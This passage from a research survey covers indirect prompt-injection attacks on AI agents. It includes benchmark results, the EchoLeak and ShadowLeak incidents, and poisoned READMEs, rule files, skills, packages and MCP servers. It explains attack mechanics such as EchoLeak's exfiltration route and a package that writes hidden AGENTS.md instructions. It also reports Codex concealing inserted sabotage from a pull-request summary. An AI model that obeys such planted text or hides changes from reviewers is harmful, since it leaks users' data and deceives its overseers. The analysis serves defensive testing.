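| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
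| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate for different reasons, so a developer who saw only the rates would miss the change in behavior. The older model often got lost or failed to finish. The newer one always found the payload, then either recognized the attack or carried it out in full.

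The latest models seldom take even the first step of an attack, which is to click a planted button or link. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counted how often agents did so on nine sandboxed websites. GPT-4o clicked in 74.6% of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1.9%. The overall attack success rates are higher, at 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, because they include attacks added to the user's own instruction, which a malicious website cannot alter. The attacker was not very strong, however, as a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the payloads, with 100 runs per website.

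### One step or several

*Conartist* (Rong, Lu et al., November 2026) compares direct attacks with attacks spread over several steps. It includes 576 test cases for OpenClaw, in settings such as email, databases, travel booking and web browsing. A direct attack states the attacker's goal as one plain instruction. In a multi-step attack, the attacker plants plausible but false information in material the agent will read, so that a harmful step seems to belong to the user's task, and revises the story when the agent objects. Programs compare the environment before and after each run and check the logs of local servers that stand in for the outside world.

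The table shows the share of cases in which each method succeeded within three attempts. Rong and colleagues adapted MUZZLE, originally made for web agents, to the other settings.

| Model | Single step | Fixed, several steps | MUZZLE | Conartist | Conartist, web browsing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 3.0% | 17.7% | 32.1% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 22.9% | 16.1% |
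| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 2.1% | 5.6% | 17.2% | 3.6% |

Fixed multi-step attacks rarely succeeded, so splitting an attack into steps is not enough by itself. Conartist's success came mostly from adaptation. When Rong and colleagues switched off the part that revises its false information, its success rate on the OpenClaw cases fell from 32.1% to 1.9%. The overall rates are also not a reliable guide to attacks through websites. In the 56 web-browsing cases (last column), Conartist never succeeded against GPT-5.4 and succeeded only twice against Claude Haiku 5.5.

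Conartist did better on the forum from RedTeamCUA, where agents work through a graphical interface. It succeeded in 16 of 24 cases against Qwen3.5-Plus, while MUZZLE succeeded in 9. It still succeeded in 4 cases against Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has an extra detector that screens new screenshots for injections. But the detector also stopped the agent from completing any of its user's tasks under the crudest attacks, so an attacker could disable the agent with a payload that had no chance of hijacking it.

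The attacker in these tests knew what the user would ask and could watch how the agent reacted. Rong and colleagues also tried strategies learned this way on changed tasks, with no feedback from the victim. The success rate fell to 3.65% when they altered the user's goal and to 2.78% when they assigned tasks at random. Those rates are probably closer to what an attacker who doesn't know the user's task could expect from a payload left on a public page, although a page with many visitors gives the attacker many chances.

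### What an audit could reproduce

Published success rates for attacks on browsing agents reach 98%. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (June 2026) tested whether the techniques behind them still worked. He built eight small websites, wrote 56 attack templates by hand, some from descriptions in earlier papers, and ran 793 episodes. On multi-step tasks, the attacks succeeded in 0 of 140 episodes against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate for payloads of this kind at 2.6%. He excluded one banking task because its correct answer changed during the experiment. Including it would make the result 2 of 158.

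The resistance seems to come from the models' training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its standing instructions told it to follow any notices on the page. Saban also quotes Anthropic's own figures, in which attacks succeeded in 49.36% of browser scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The audit was less thorough than its 793 episodes suggest. Of these, 564 were single-step tests on two older models, where attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time. Only two episodes used the template based on MUZZLE. Saban did not try to reproduce RedTeamCUA, and he could not rerun attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of *WASP*'s targets, because Anthropic had withdrawn the model. He found that nobody could check the headline figures in four of the six papers he audited, because the models behind them were no longer available and the exact payloads were unpublished. That seems too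 harsh on *WASP*, which published its templates and code.

Saban attributes the high published rates mainly to automatically optimized wording, which handwritten imitations fail to capture. His own test of this was inconclusive. A simple automated search also succeeded in none of 100 episodes, but it had only five tries per combination of task and template, while the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13.

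RedTeamCUA's template was also handwritten, yet it succeeded in half of the selected cases against Claude Opus 4.6, so optimized wording cannot explain its results. The user's request may matter more. RedTeamCUA's users want the agent to follow a stranger's installation advice, so a harmful command can look like one more step. Another of Saban's experiments fits this explanation. He put handwritten attacks into instruction files, which coding agents are supposed to obey, and the best one succeeded in all 40 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 with GPT-5.4.

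### When the agent suspects a test

All these environments contain clues that they are artificial. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists mock websites among the cues models use to recognize a test. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a browsing agent treats a malicious page differently when it recognizes the page as a test, so how much this skews test results is unknown.

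An agent's suspicion could bias the results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines how models act in simulated cybersecurity work, distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. An agent that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave unusually well. In a fake shop, the first agent might spend money it believes to be fake, and the second might refuse to buy anything. Most of the models in the investigation considered, in a majority of samples, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated, though all except GPT-6 Astra more often described them as real.

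The closest measurement is from simulated robots in *SayDo* (2026), where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the caution, since more obvious hazards could have prompted both. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted remarks about a possible test into models' reasoning or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers.

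Models show less suspicion when tests are more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use, but at most 2.6 times as often in simulations of ordinary deployment. For websites, testers could measure the effect directly by placing the same harmless payload on a copied page and, through a proxy, on the original, then comparing how often the agent follows it.

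## Weaponized documents: hostile files in simulated workplaces

An agent in an office mostly reads emails, contracts and notes that the company's own staff wrote. It has good reason to act on many of them. For example, a note in a case file asking a junior lawyer to copy in the client is usually a real instruction. An attacker who gets a document into the same collection can exploit the agent's trust in these files. To test for this, red teams need a simulated workplace with believable records and colleagues the agent can write to.

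### Fifty copied services

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated workplace that covers 14 domains, including finance, medicine, travel and customer service. Its more than 50 environments imitate products such as Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Each environment has its own database and screens, as well as an MCP server for agents. The server's tools match the names, descriptions, inputs and outputs of those on the official server or a popular community version. An agent can therefore use the copy much as it would use the real service, without moving real money if it makes a mistaken payment.

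Every service runs in a container, a sealed software package that testers can run many copies of at once. A setup script loads the service with the data for one task, such as a mailbox whose emails fit an invented employee's job. A reset command returns the service to any saved state.

After the run, a program checks the services to see whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether PayPal processed the payment. The agent's closing message would be unreliable evidence of the outcome. In separate tests, the user directly asked a legal agent to commit misconduct, and the agent running GPT-5.2 failed to complete 81 of these requests. In 22% of those cases, it took harmful steps, such as sending emails or creating invoices, before it stopped. The attack success rate excludes these cases because the agent did not fully achieve the goal.

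Realism on this scale takes a lot of labor and money. The project took 17 red-teaming specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model usage fees.

### An attacker that chooses where to write

The platform's automated attacker, DTap-Red, starts with a malicious goal and the program that checks whether the attack achieved it. In each environment, it can use a fixed list of injection points, such as an incoming email, a calendar invitation or a public review. Depending on the threat model, it may also change tool descriptions or "skills", which are packages of instructions that agents load for particular jobs.

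DTap-Red looks up what worked for similar goals, picks a method from a library of more than 200 and places its payload. It experiments widely at first and later relies more on methods that have succeeded. When an attack fails, it diagnoses the failure and changes the payload's location or wording, much as MUZZLE does. It can also split an attack across several places. In one example, an email, a Slack message and a calendar note each looked like routine office work but together led the agent to pay the attacker.

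Chen and colleagues ran this search against an agent based on GPT-5.1, then replayed the resulting payloads unchanged on other agents, so the attacks were adapted only to GPT-5.1. Across all domains, the success rate of attacks through third-party content ranged from 17.7% of scenarios for GPT-5.5 running in OpenClaw to 55.7% for Gemini 3 Pro running in Google's agent software. Given how much CAISI gained by tailoring its payloads to one model, an attacker who tuned these to GPT-5.5 would probably do better than 17.7%.

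### A law firm from start to finish

The legal domain simulates a law firm. Its research database holds 116 federal statutes and real federal court opinions from CourtListener, a public collection. The firm's 195 case files, called matters, are invented and include client details, confidential strategy notes and a vault of stored documents. The agent has 37 legal tools and, in most tasks, an email account, Slack or both. A typical task is to read a matter, check the documents, research the law, draft a memo and send it to a partner.

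Chen and colleagues paired each of 200 such tasks with an attacker's goal from one of 12 categories. The goals include leaking strategy to the other side, slipping a damaging admission into a filing and concealing a judge's conflict of interest. The attacker can write in the matter's notes, alter or add documents in the vault, annotate court opinions and add fields to a tool's results. The attacker may not falsify a statute or a court opinion, because that would mislead a human lawyer just as easily.

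In 67 tasks the payload is in the firm's records or research material, in 67 it is in tool descriptions (tool poisoning), and in 66 it is in both. One of the combined attacks is set in an invented patent dispute, where the firm's partners want a confidential memo on how much to settle for. The attacker adds a memo to the vault about a fictitious court order that requires the two sides to exchange their settlement positions, and puts matching reminders in the descriptions of the drafting and filing tools. The agent, running GPT-5.4, read the case documents, researched damages, wrote the settlement memo and emailed all of it to opposing counsel.

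Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the attacker and had up to five rounds per task. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 64% of tasks through records alone, 91% through tool descriptions alone and 95% through both. In the finance domain, attacks without tool descriptions succeeded 18% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to trust, since the finance agent reads web pages while the legal agent reads what look like a partner's instructions. That is plausible, but the goals also differed, and models may be more cautious about moving money.

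The next table shows the share of legal scenarios in which the replayed attacks succeeded, and the share of ordinary legal tasks each agent completed when no attack was present.

| Agent software | Model | Attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 85.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 30.9% | 9.7% |
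| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% | 87.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 79.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 92.6% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.6% | 92.6% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 90.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 86.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 93.1% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.5% | 94.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B looks safer than GPT-5.4 only because the material often didn't fit in its context window, so it missed the payload. Claude's low attack success rates can't be explained by incompetence, since Claude Opus 4.6 did the user's work as well as any model. The attacker practiced on a GPT model, so the payloads may have worked less well on Claude for that reason. That can't explain the whole gap, because the same payloads worked on Gemini and DeepSeek.

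Under attack, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code ignored the planted instruction and finished the user's task in 77% of scenarios. It typically did so without comment, so the firm would not have learned that someone had tampered with its files. The judge counts a task as finished if the agent produced a substantial document containing certain keywords, so a bad memo could also pass.

Chen and colleagues give the attacker generous access, with injection points that they say represent a hacked case-management system, an insider or a hacked legal research service. Someone who can edit a firm's strategy notes can probably also read them, so they wouldn't need an agent to leak them and would gain more from sabotaging a filing. The opposing party in a lawsuit has less access, but can get a document into the vault by sending it as evidence. The 64% success rate combines planted documents with edited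 notes, so a firm worried about its opponents can't tell how often planted documents alone succeed.

### EchoLeak: one email and a whole product

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. A stranger with no access to the company's systems could make it leak confidential data by sending an employee a single email. The attack could work when the employee later asked Copilot a question, even if they hadn't opened the email or clicked on anything.

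*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the obstacles that the email had to pass. Microsoft's filter screened incoming text for injections, but it let this email through because it read like a request to the employee. Copilot reads only what its search retrieves as relevant to the employee's question, so the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many office topics to make retrieval more likely. The model then had to follow the email's instruction to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address in its answer.

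The data still had to leave the company. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed some link formats. The employee's browser would automatically load an image in the answer, and the request for that image could carry the data out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites, including the attacker's, on request.

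The leak required the model to obey the email, but a working link filter would still have stopped anything from leaving by this route. A tester who put the email straight into the model's input would have learned whether the model obeyed, but would not have found the flaws in the search, the link filter or the approved service. DTap would have missed these flaws too, because it copies what services look like to an agent and not Microsoft's private defenses.

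Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, recognized a pattern he had seen in a dozen products, each of which combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, ShadowLeak, in which an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a user's Gmail and send what it found to an attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

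Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Customers had nothing to install, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against them. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that companies can reportedly restrict its use of outside messages in some situations. Both changes limit what reaches the model or what the payload can do, but they don't make the model better at recognizing hostile instructions. Restricting outside messages may also make Copilot ignore a customer's genuine email.

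Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score measures how often the attack worked, and Ravia gives no success rate. EchoLeak proved that an outsider could get through every layer of a real product. DTap cannot prove that, but only its repeated runs allow a comparison between agents.

### What makes a hostile document plausible

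An agent needs a reason to open a hostile document. DTap, like AgentDojo, puts payloads in records that the agent must read to complete its task. Aim Labs had to work to make sure its email would be found, and a test of the whole product should include that step. Testers can leave the document among hundreds of others and record how often the agent opens it.

The document should also help with the user's task, or at least not interfere with it. A memo on mediation belongs in a file about settling a lawsuit, and the agent could follow its instructions and still write the memo the partners requested. DTap uses a separate judge to check whether the agent completed the user's task.

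Attacks tend to succeed more often when the harmful action is close to what the user asked for. In the legal domain, attacks that added damaging admissions to documents succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 88% of scenarios, while attacks that put threats into correspondence succeeded in 35%. Both ask the agent to write something, but an admission can pass for ordinary legal drafting more easily than a threat can. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was most vulnerable to attacks that tried to make a sentencing memo consider the defendant's social background, which succeeded in 6 of 17 scenarios. It never redirected a confidential email in the 17 scenarios that tested this. Similarly, in the medical domain, attacks that swapped in an expensive drug succeeded in 31% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the agent, but attacks that called for an absurd number of tests never succeeded against most models.

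An attack can also succeed when its goal is not close to the user's request. In DTap's telecom domain, a user asked for a summary of a technicians' forum thread. A payload in the thread, together with a poisoned tool, led GPT-5.2 to refund a non-refundable gift card before delivering the summary.

Testers can also make a document too plausible. Chen and colleagues want payloads that a human professional would find odd, but a junior lawyer might well obey a convincing memo about a court order. If most junior lawyers did, the test would reveal a weakness in the firm's procedures more than in the agent. An easy way to find out is to give the same files to a few junior lawyers.

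*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, makes its attacks plausible by basing them on real attack chains that the company has discovered. It places them in long tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark to have recorded successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, so newer models are not immune to attacks in workplace settings.

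### Changing one thing at a time

A success rate for one agent and one document doesn't show which feature made the attack work. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an "isolated-variable" method from a study of 14 models. Testers change one factor, such as the model or the location of the payload, and keep everything else fixed. If they change the model and the agent software together, they cannot tell which made the difference.

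Some of DTap's comparisons change both the agent software and the model. Chen and colleagues credit OpenClaw with stronger safeguards against poisoned tools because these attacks succeeded in 21.1% of cases on OpenClaw and 63.4% on Google's software. But the OpenClaw agent ran GPT-5.5 and the Google agent ran Gemini 3 Pro, so the difference may come from the model. The following comparisons change only the software or only the model.

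| Changed | Kept the same | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software to OpenClaw | GPT-5.2, legal tasks | 66.2% to 65.0% |
| OpenAI's software to OpenClaw | GPT-5.2, finance tasks | 40.4% to 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw, legal tasks | 65.0% to 40.7% |
| GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw, legal tasks | 65.0% to 12.5% |

Changing the model made a large difference in legal work, while changing the agent software mattered in finance but made almost no difference in legal work. Chen and colleagues attribute this to agent software handling web pages differently but passing on structured records, such as matter notes, in much the same way. A company that tested OpenClaw only on finance tasks might wrongly expect it to protect its lawyers too.

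The injection points are harder to compare, because the 64% for records and the 91% for tool descriptions come from different tasks, and the attacker wrote different payloads for each. These rates show how often an attacker could succeed through each channel with five rounds of revision, but not whether an agent trusts a tool description more than a memo with the same wording. To find that out, testers would have to put one fixed payload in both places, with the same task and goal, and run each version many times.

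An adaptive attacker makes it harder to isolate the effect of a payload's location, because it rewrites the payload whenever conditions change. Testers can fix the wording to measure that effect, or give the attacker the same budget in each location to measure the risk there. The second approach is more useful for deciding which channel to protect first, since a real attacker would also adapt the wording to the location.

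## Poisoned repositories: README files, agent instructions and packages

The location of a payload also matters in software projects, because a coding agent reads some files to learn about the code and others to find out what to do. A project keeps its files in a repository, which usually includes a README, a document that explains what the program does and how to install it. When a developer asks an agent to get a new project running, the agent opens the README to find the installation commands and run them. It therefore can't treat every command it reads as suspicious, as an agent comparing hotels on the web could.

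Coding agents can also do a lot of damage in a single step. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that an unrestricted shell command can read secrets, reach the network, install packages and rewrite the project's history, all with the user's privileges. On a developer's computer, one command can both find a secret and send it, whereas stealing the booking code in the hotel example took two steps.

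### Who can write where

Outsiders can most easily write in the places that agents trust least. The table is ordered from least to most trusted, where trust means how readily the agent, or the software around it, acts on the content.

| Place | Who can write there | How it affects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and code comments | Anyone with an account can open an issue, but a comment must first get into the project's code | The agent reads them as information about a problem or the code |
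| README | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | The agent opens it to find setup steps and expects to follow them |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | The same people, plus any program that can write to the project's folder | The agent's software loads them automatically as guidance for every task |
| Packages and skills | Whoever publishes them | A package's code can run without persuading the model of anything, and a skill supplies both instructions and scripts |

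Packages are ready-made code that a program relies on, and some MCP servers arrive as packages too.

The order is only a rule of thumb, because an agent whose job is to implement requests will treat an issue as instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a small Discord game whose owner has an agent build the features that players request. One player requested a new command and also asked the agent to award them a million points and keep this secret during review.

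A census of GitHub, a code-hosting site, searched for text invisible to people but readable by agents. Among 142.7 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a project), it found 43 attacks, 39 of them in issues. Two million READMEs contained four attacks, a higher rate per document, but these were only two different payloads, each with a copy. More than half of the 43 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, for example to sort incoming issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's configuration first, and a realistic test should let its attacker do the same.

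Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five recent models playing the targeted agents, with mock tools that executed nothing. Four models never complied. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with 8 (19%). It is a small, fast model of the kind a project might run on every new issue. It followed half of the attacks that tried to forge its verdict on an issue, but only 4 of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with none, but it returned no answer to 22, and to 6 even after the researchers removed the hidden text, so some of its safety came from not doing its job. Each model responded to each attack only once, and nobody revised the payloads, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

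### Instructions planted in a README

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent obeys a README that tells it to give away a private file. They collected 500 READMEs from real projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), split evenly across five programming languages. One annotator inserted a malicious instruction into the setup or requirements section of each, and two others checked that it looked plausible there. The main target was a computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to the command line, files and network.

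An attack counted as a success only if the private file reached the researchers' server. For each experiment, Kao and colleagues ran the agent on three random samples of 200 READMEs and averaged the results. The attacks succeeded in up to 85% of cases. Direct commands worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional. The agent uploaded the file in six of seven runs but emailed it in only one of seven, though with so few runs, much of the difference could be due to chance.

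Kao and colleagues also tested four other models in a simulation. In 46% to 79% of cases, the models called a function that would have leaked data. No data could leave the simulation, so these figures aren't comparable with the 85%. Another agent, OpenDevin, wrote the correct command to copy the file to the attacker, but its sandbox blocked the connection. Kao and colleagues call this "a capability gap, not a security gap". A company would have good reason to disagree, since a blocked connection prevents the theft even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

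To test whether people would notice the payloads, 15 participants from a European university reviewed three READMEs each. None identified the planted instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews the participant found nothing abnormal, in 18 they complained only about grammar or awkward phrasing, and in 3 they had a vague sense that something was inappropriate. But the instructions were to point out sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, with no mention of security. The experiment shows that people can miss a payload during ordinary proofreading, but a maintainer checking a stranger's pull request for sabotage might still notice it.

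Kao and colleagues also conclude that no existing detector works reliably without too many false alarms. That seems too pessimistic about GPT-4o, which flagged 90% of the poisoned READMEs and none of the clean ones when given a simple prompt asking whether the file was safe. It flagged only 30% when the payload was in a linked document, but a scanner could fetch and check that document too.

Agents do not always follow commands they read in a README. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) placed a blunt order to run a script in the READMEs of ten repositories. The agent usually read that part of the file, but it complied in only 8% of cases when the order was at the beginning, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. Disguising the order as part of the model's own input format raised compliance at the end of the file to 20%. These rates may be lower than in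 the 85% study partly because that study's payloads looked like setup steps, while this order was openly worded as an override. Differences between the agents may also explain part of the gap, so neither study gives a reliable rate for READMEs in general.

### When the user's request runs the payload

Attackers can also put malicious code in files that the agent will run as part of its job. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in 20 real repositories by planting code that sent a secret to a mock server. They hid it in the build configuration when the user's request was to install the project, and in the test files for the other three requests. The experiment had 1,920 runs, all using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and permission to do everything without asking.

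The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, 24.9% for installing and building it, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Three of these requests had the payload in the same kind of file, so the task must account for most of the gap between 45.5% and 8.6%. An agent running tests runs the poisoned file and seldom inspects it first, while an agent fixing a bug often never runs it. When the agent had read the payload, it raised an alarm in 35.7% of installation runs but only 11.3% of test runs.

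Zhu and colleagues also gave some agents explicit security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. These agents warned the user more often, but the attack success rate did not fall significantly, often because the warning came after the code had run. Counting warnings as successful defenses would therefore have overstated how well the rules worked.

It is hard to say how much of the 45.5% is due to the agent. A developer who typed the test command by hand would run the same code, probably without reading it, and leak the secret every time. To measure the risk an agent adds, the study would have had to include developers doing the same tasks in the same repositories.

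### Rule files: "Your AI, My Shell"

Instruction files carry more authority than a README, and attackers don't have to guess which task will make the agent open them. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks through such files on two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers often download ready-made rule files that tell these agents how to write code. Liu and colleagues took five from a popular public collection, paired each with a matching open-source project, and added a payload to the rules.

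They wrote 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They based the payloads on Atomic Red Team, an open library of short tests that each perform one ATT&CK technique. They reworded descriptions that sounded malicious and presented each action as a required part of the job. A script then opened the editor and asked the agent to refactor the project according to the rules. Both editors were allowed to run commands without the user's approval.

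Attack success rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.1% for Cursor with automatic model selection. The editor also affected the rate. On the same project with Claude 4 Sonnet, attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot.

An attack counted as successful even if the agent ran only part of the intended command. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full. If that share holds for Cursor's best-known result, an 84% success rate, about 75% of the attacks ran in full. The payloads also differed greatly in severity. In Cursor, those that only gathered information about the computer succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those that sent data out.

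In a smaller test with 20 payloads, changing the user's request had little effect, and between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded each time. The request mattered more for poisoned test files, whereas the agent reads the rules whatever the task. The framing of the payload had a much larger effect than the request. One weaker version succeeded only once, and another never succeeded.

Asking the user to approve commands would not have solved the problem. In another run of all 314 payloads, Liu and colleagues told the agent to write the commands into the project's source code. The resulting code contained malicious patterns in 277 cases and would run the next time the developer started the program. The models they tested are now old, so Saban's results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are better evidence that instruction files are still a weak point.

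### A package that writes the agent's instructions

To poison AGENTS.md directly, an attacker needs write access to the victim's repository, and a reviewer may notice the edit. But companies routinely install packages written by strangers, and few read all the code. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's AI red team wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it to print "Hello, World!", then asked Codex to change the greeting.

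Codex worked in a separate environment with no internet access. The library checked whether it was running inside Codex and did nothing if it wasn't, so a developer who tried the program on an ordinary computer would have seen nothing odd. Inside Codex, it created an AGENTS.md file with instructions to insert a five-minute pause into the program, ignore the user's request and not mention the pause. Codex followed the instructions and also added a code comment asking any AI summarizer to leave the pause out. The summary of its pull request left it out.

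The repository did not track the new file, so a reviewer reading the project's history would not have found it. The pause and the comment were both visible in the changed code. NVIDIA's published code also still has the old greeting, which a developer would soon notice. The attack would therefore fool someone who read only the summary, but probably not someone who looked at the change. NVIDIA describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate.

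The red team reported the attack to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised package and whether reviewers would see the change. On August 19, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA considers this assessment fair, because the attacker must already control a package that the victim installs and whose code runs in the victim's environment.

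OpenAI's argument is even stronger in the demonstration because the finished program calls the malicious library every time it starts, so the library could have paused for five minutes itself. An attacker gains more from the agent if the developer merges the pull request and later removes the library, because the sabotage stays in the company's own code. NVIDIA also suggests that a malicious pull request could run code in the automated checks on GitHub, which the package might not otherwise reach. To settle the dispute, testers could give the same package the same goal with and without an agent to misuse, and compare how far it gets.

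### Skills that have to work

Skills combine the dangers of packages and instruction files. Vendors sell or give away scanners that are supposed to detect malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests these scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public sources and 27 from the scanners' own test suites. A language model with its refusals removed generated the other 3,214, using real malware and known prompt injections as examples and popular harmless skills as cover.

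Each generated skill had to pass a trial in which Guo and colleagues installed it in a sandboxed coding agent and gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded which files the agent's processes opened, which programs they started and which servers they tried to contact. The skill passed if the record showed a sign of the intended attack, or if a second language model judged with enough confidence that the attack had taken place. If the skill failed, the generator received an explanation and could try again, up to three times.

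Of 3,757 candidates, 543 failed the trial. The pass rate was 94.5% for malicious code, 75.8% for planted instructions, and only 62.5% for instructions concealed from human readers. A benchmark that skipped the trial would have included these failures, most of which were planted instructions.

Duds make agents and filters look better than they are, because each one counts as a blocked attack. If 38 of 100 payloads could never work and half of the rest succeed, the measured attack success rate is 31% instead of 50%. In tests of scanners, duds make accurate scanners look worse, because correctly recognizing a dud as harmless counts as missing an attack. They also reward scanners that flag any alarming phrase.

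The trial is less strict for planted instructions than for code. Guo and colleagues counted a skill as working even if the agent noticed the instruction and refused to follow it, reasoning that the skill contained something a careful agent would flag. This is reasonable for testing scanners, which should catch such a skill, but it means that not all of the 1,300 verified skills of this kind did harm. Researchers also can't use the collection to estimate how often attacks succeed, because the trial already removed most of the failures.

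Working samples can still give a misleading result if they are too alike. Of the 703 skills from public sources, 607 told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 569. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, detected 87.9% of these but only 21.6% of the whole collection. Sentry's scanner, the best overall, detected 98.4%, but it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills, while VirusTotal flagged 4. Guo and colleagues consider the results on public samples alone misleading. VirusTotal's result is still quite good for a company that mainly wants to block the skills criminals have been uploading, at least until the criminals change their method.

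## Hostile MCP servers

Unlike a skill, whose files a developer can read before installing it, an MCP server is a running program, so it can send an agent harmless text during an inspection and hostile text a week later. By August 2025, more than 16,000 servers were publicly available, most written by independent developers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) found that even the websites that specialize in hosting these servers had no robust vetting.

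### How an agent uses a server

To let an agent send emails through Postmark, a commercial email service, a user can copy a few lines of settings into the configuration file of the agent's software. These lines contain either a command that starts a local MCP server on the user's computer, often after downloading it, or the web address of a remote one.

When the agent's software next starts, it launches or contacts the server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs, which the software copies into the model's input. If the user then asks the agent to email a client, the model chooses a tool by its description and fills in the recipient, subject and text. The server runs its own code on these inputs and returns a result, which the software adds to the model's input. The model then answers the user or calls another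 tool.

The server's author controls both a tool's description and the results it returns. The model has only these to judge the tool by, because it never receives the server's code.

A hostile author can put instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. The model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together, so a poisoned one can change how the agent uses another server's tools, even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Instructions can also arrive in a tool's result. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a tool books the flight the user wanted and then tells the agent to book a particular hotel as well. The author can also change a tool after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull.

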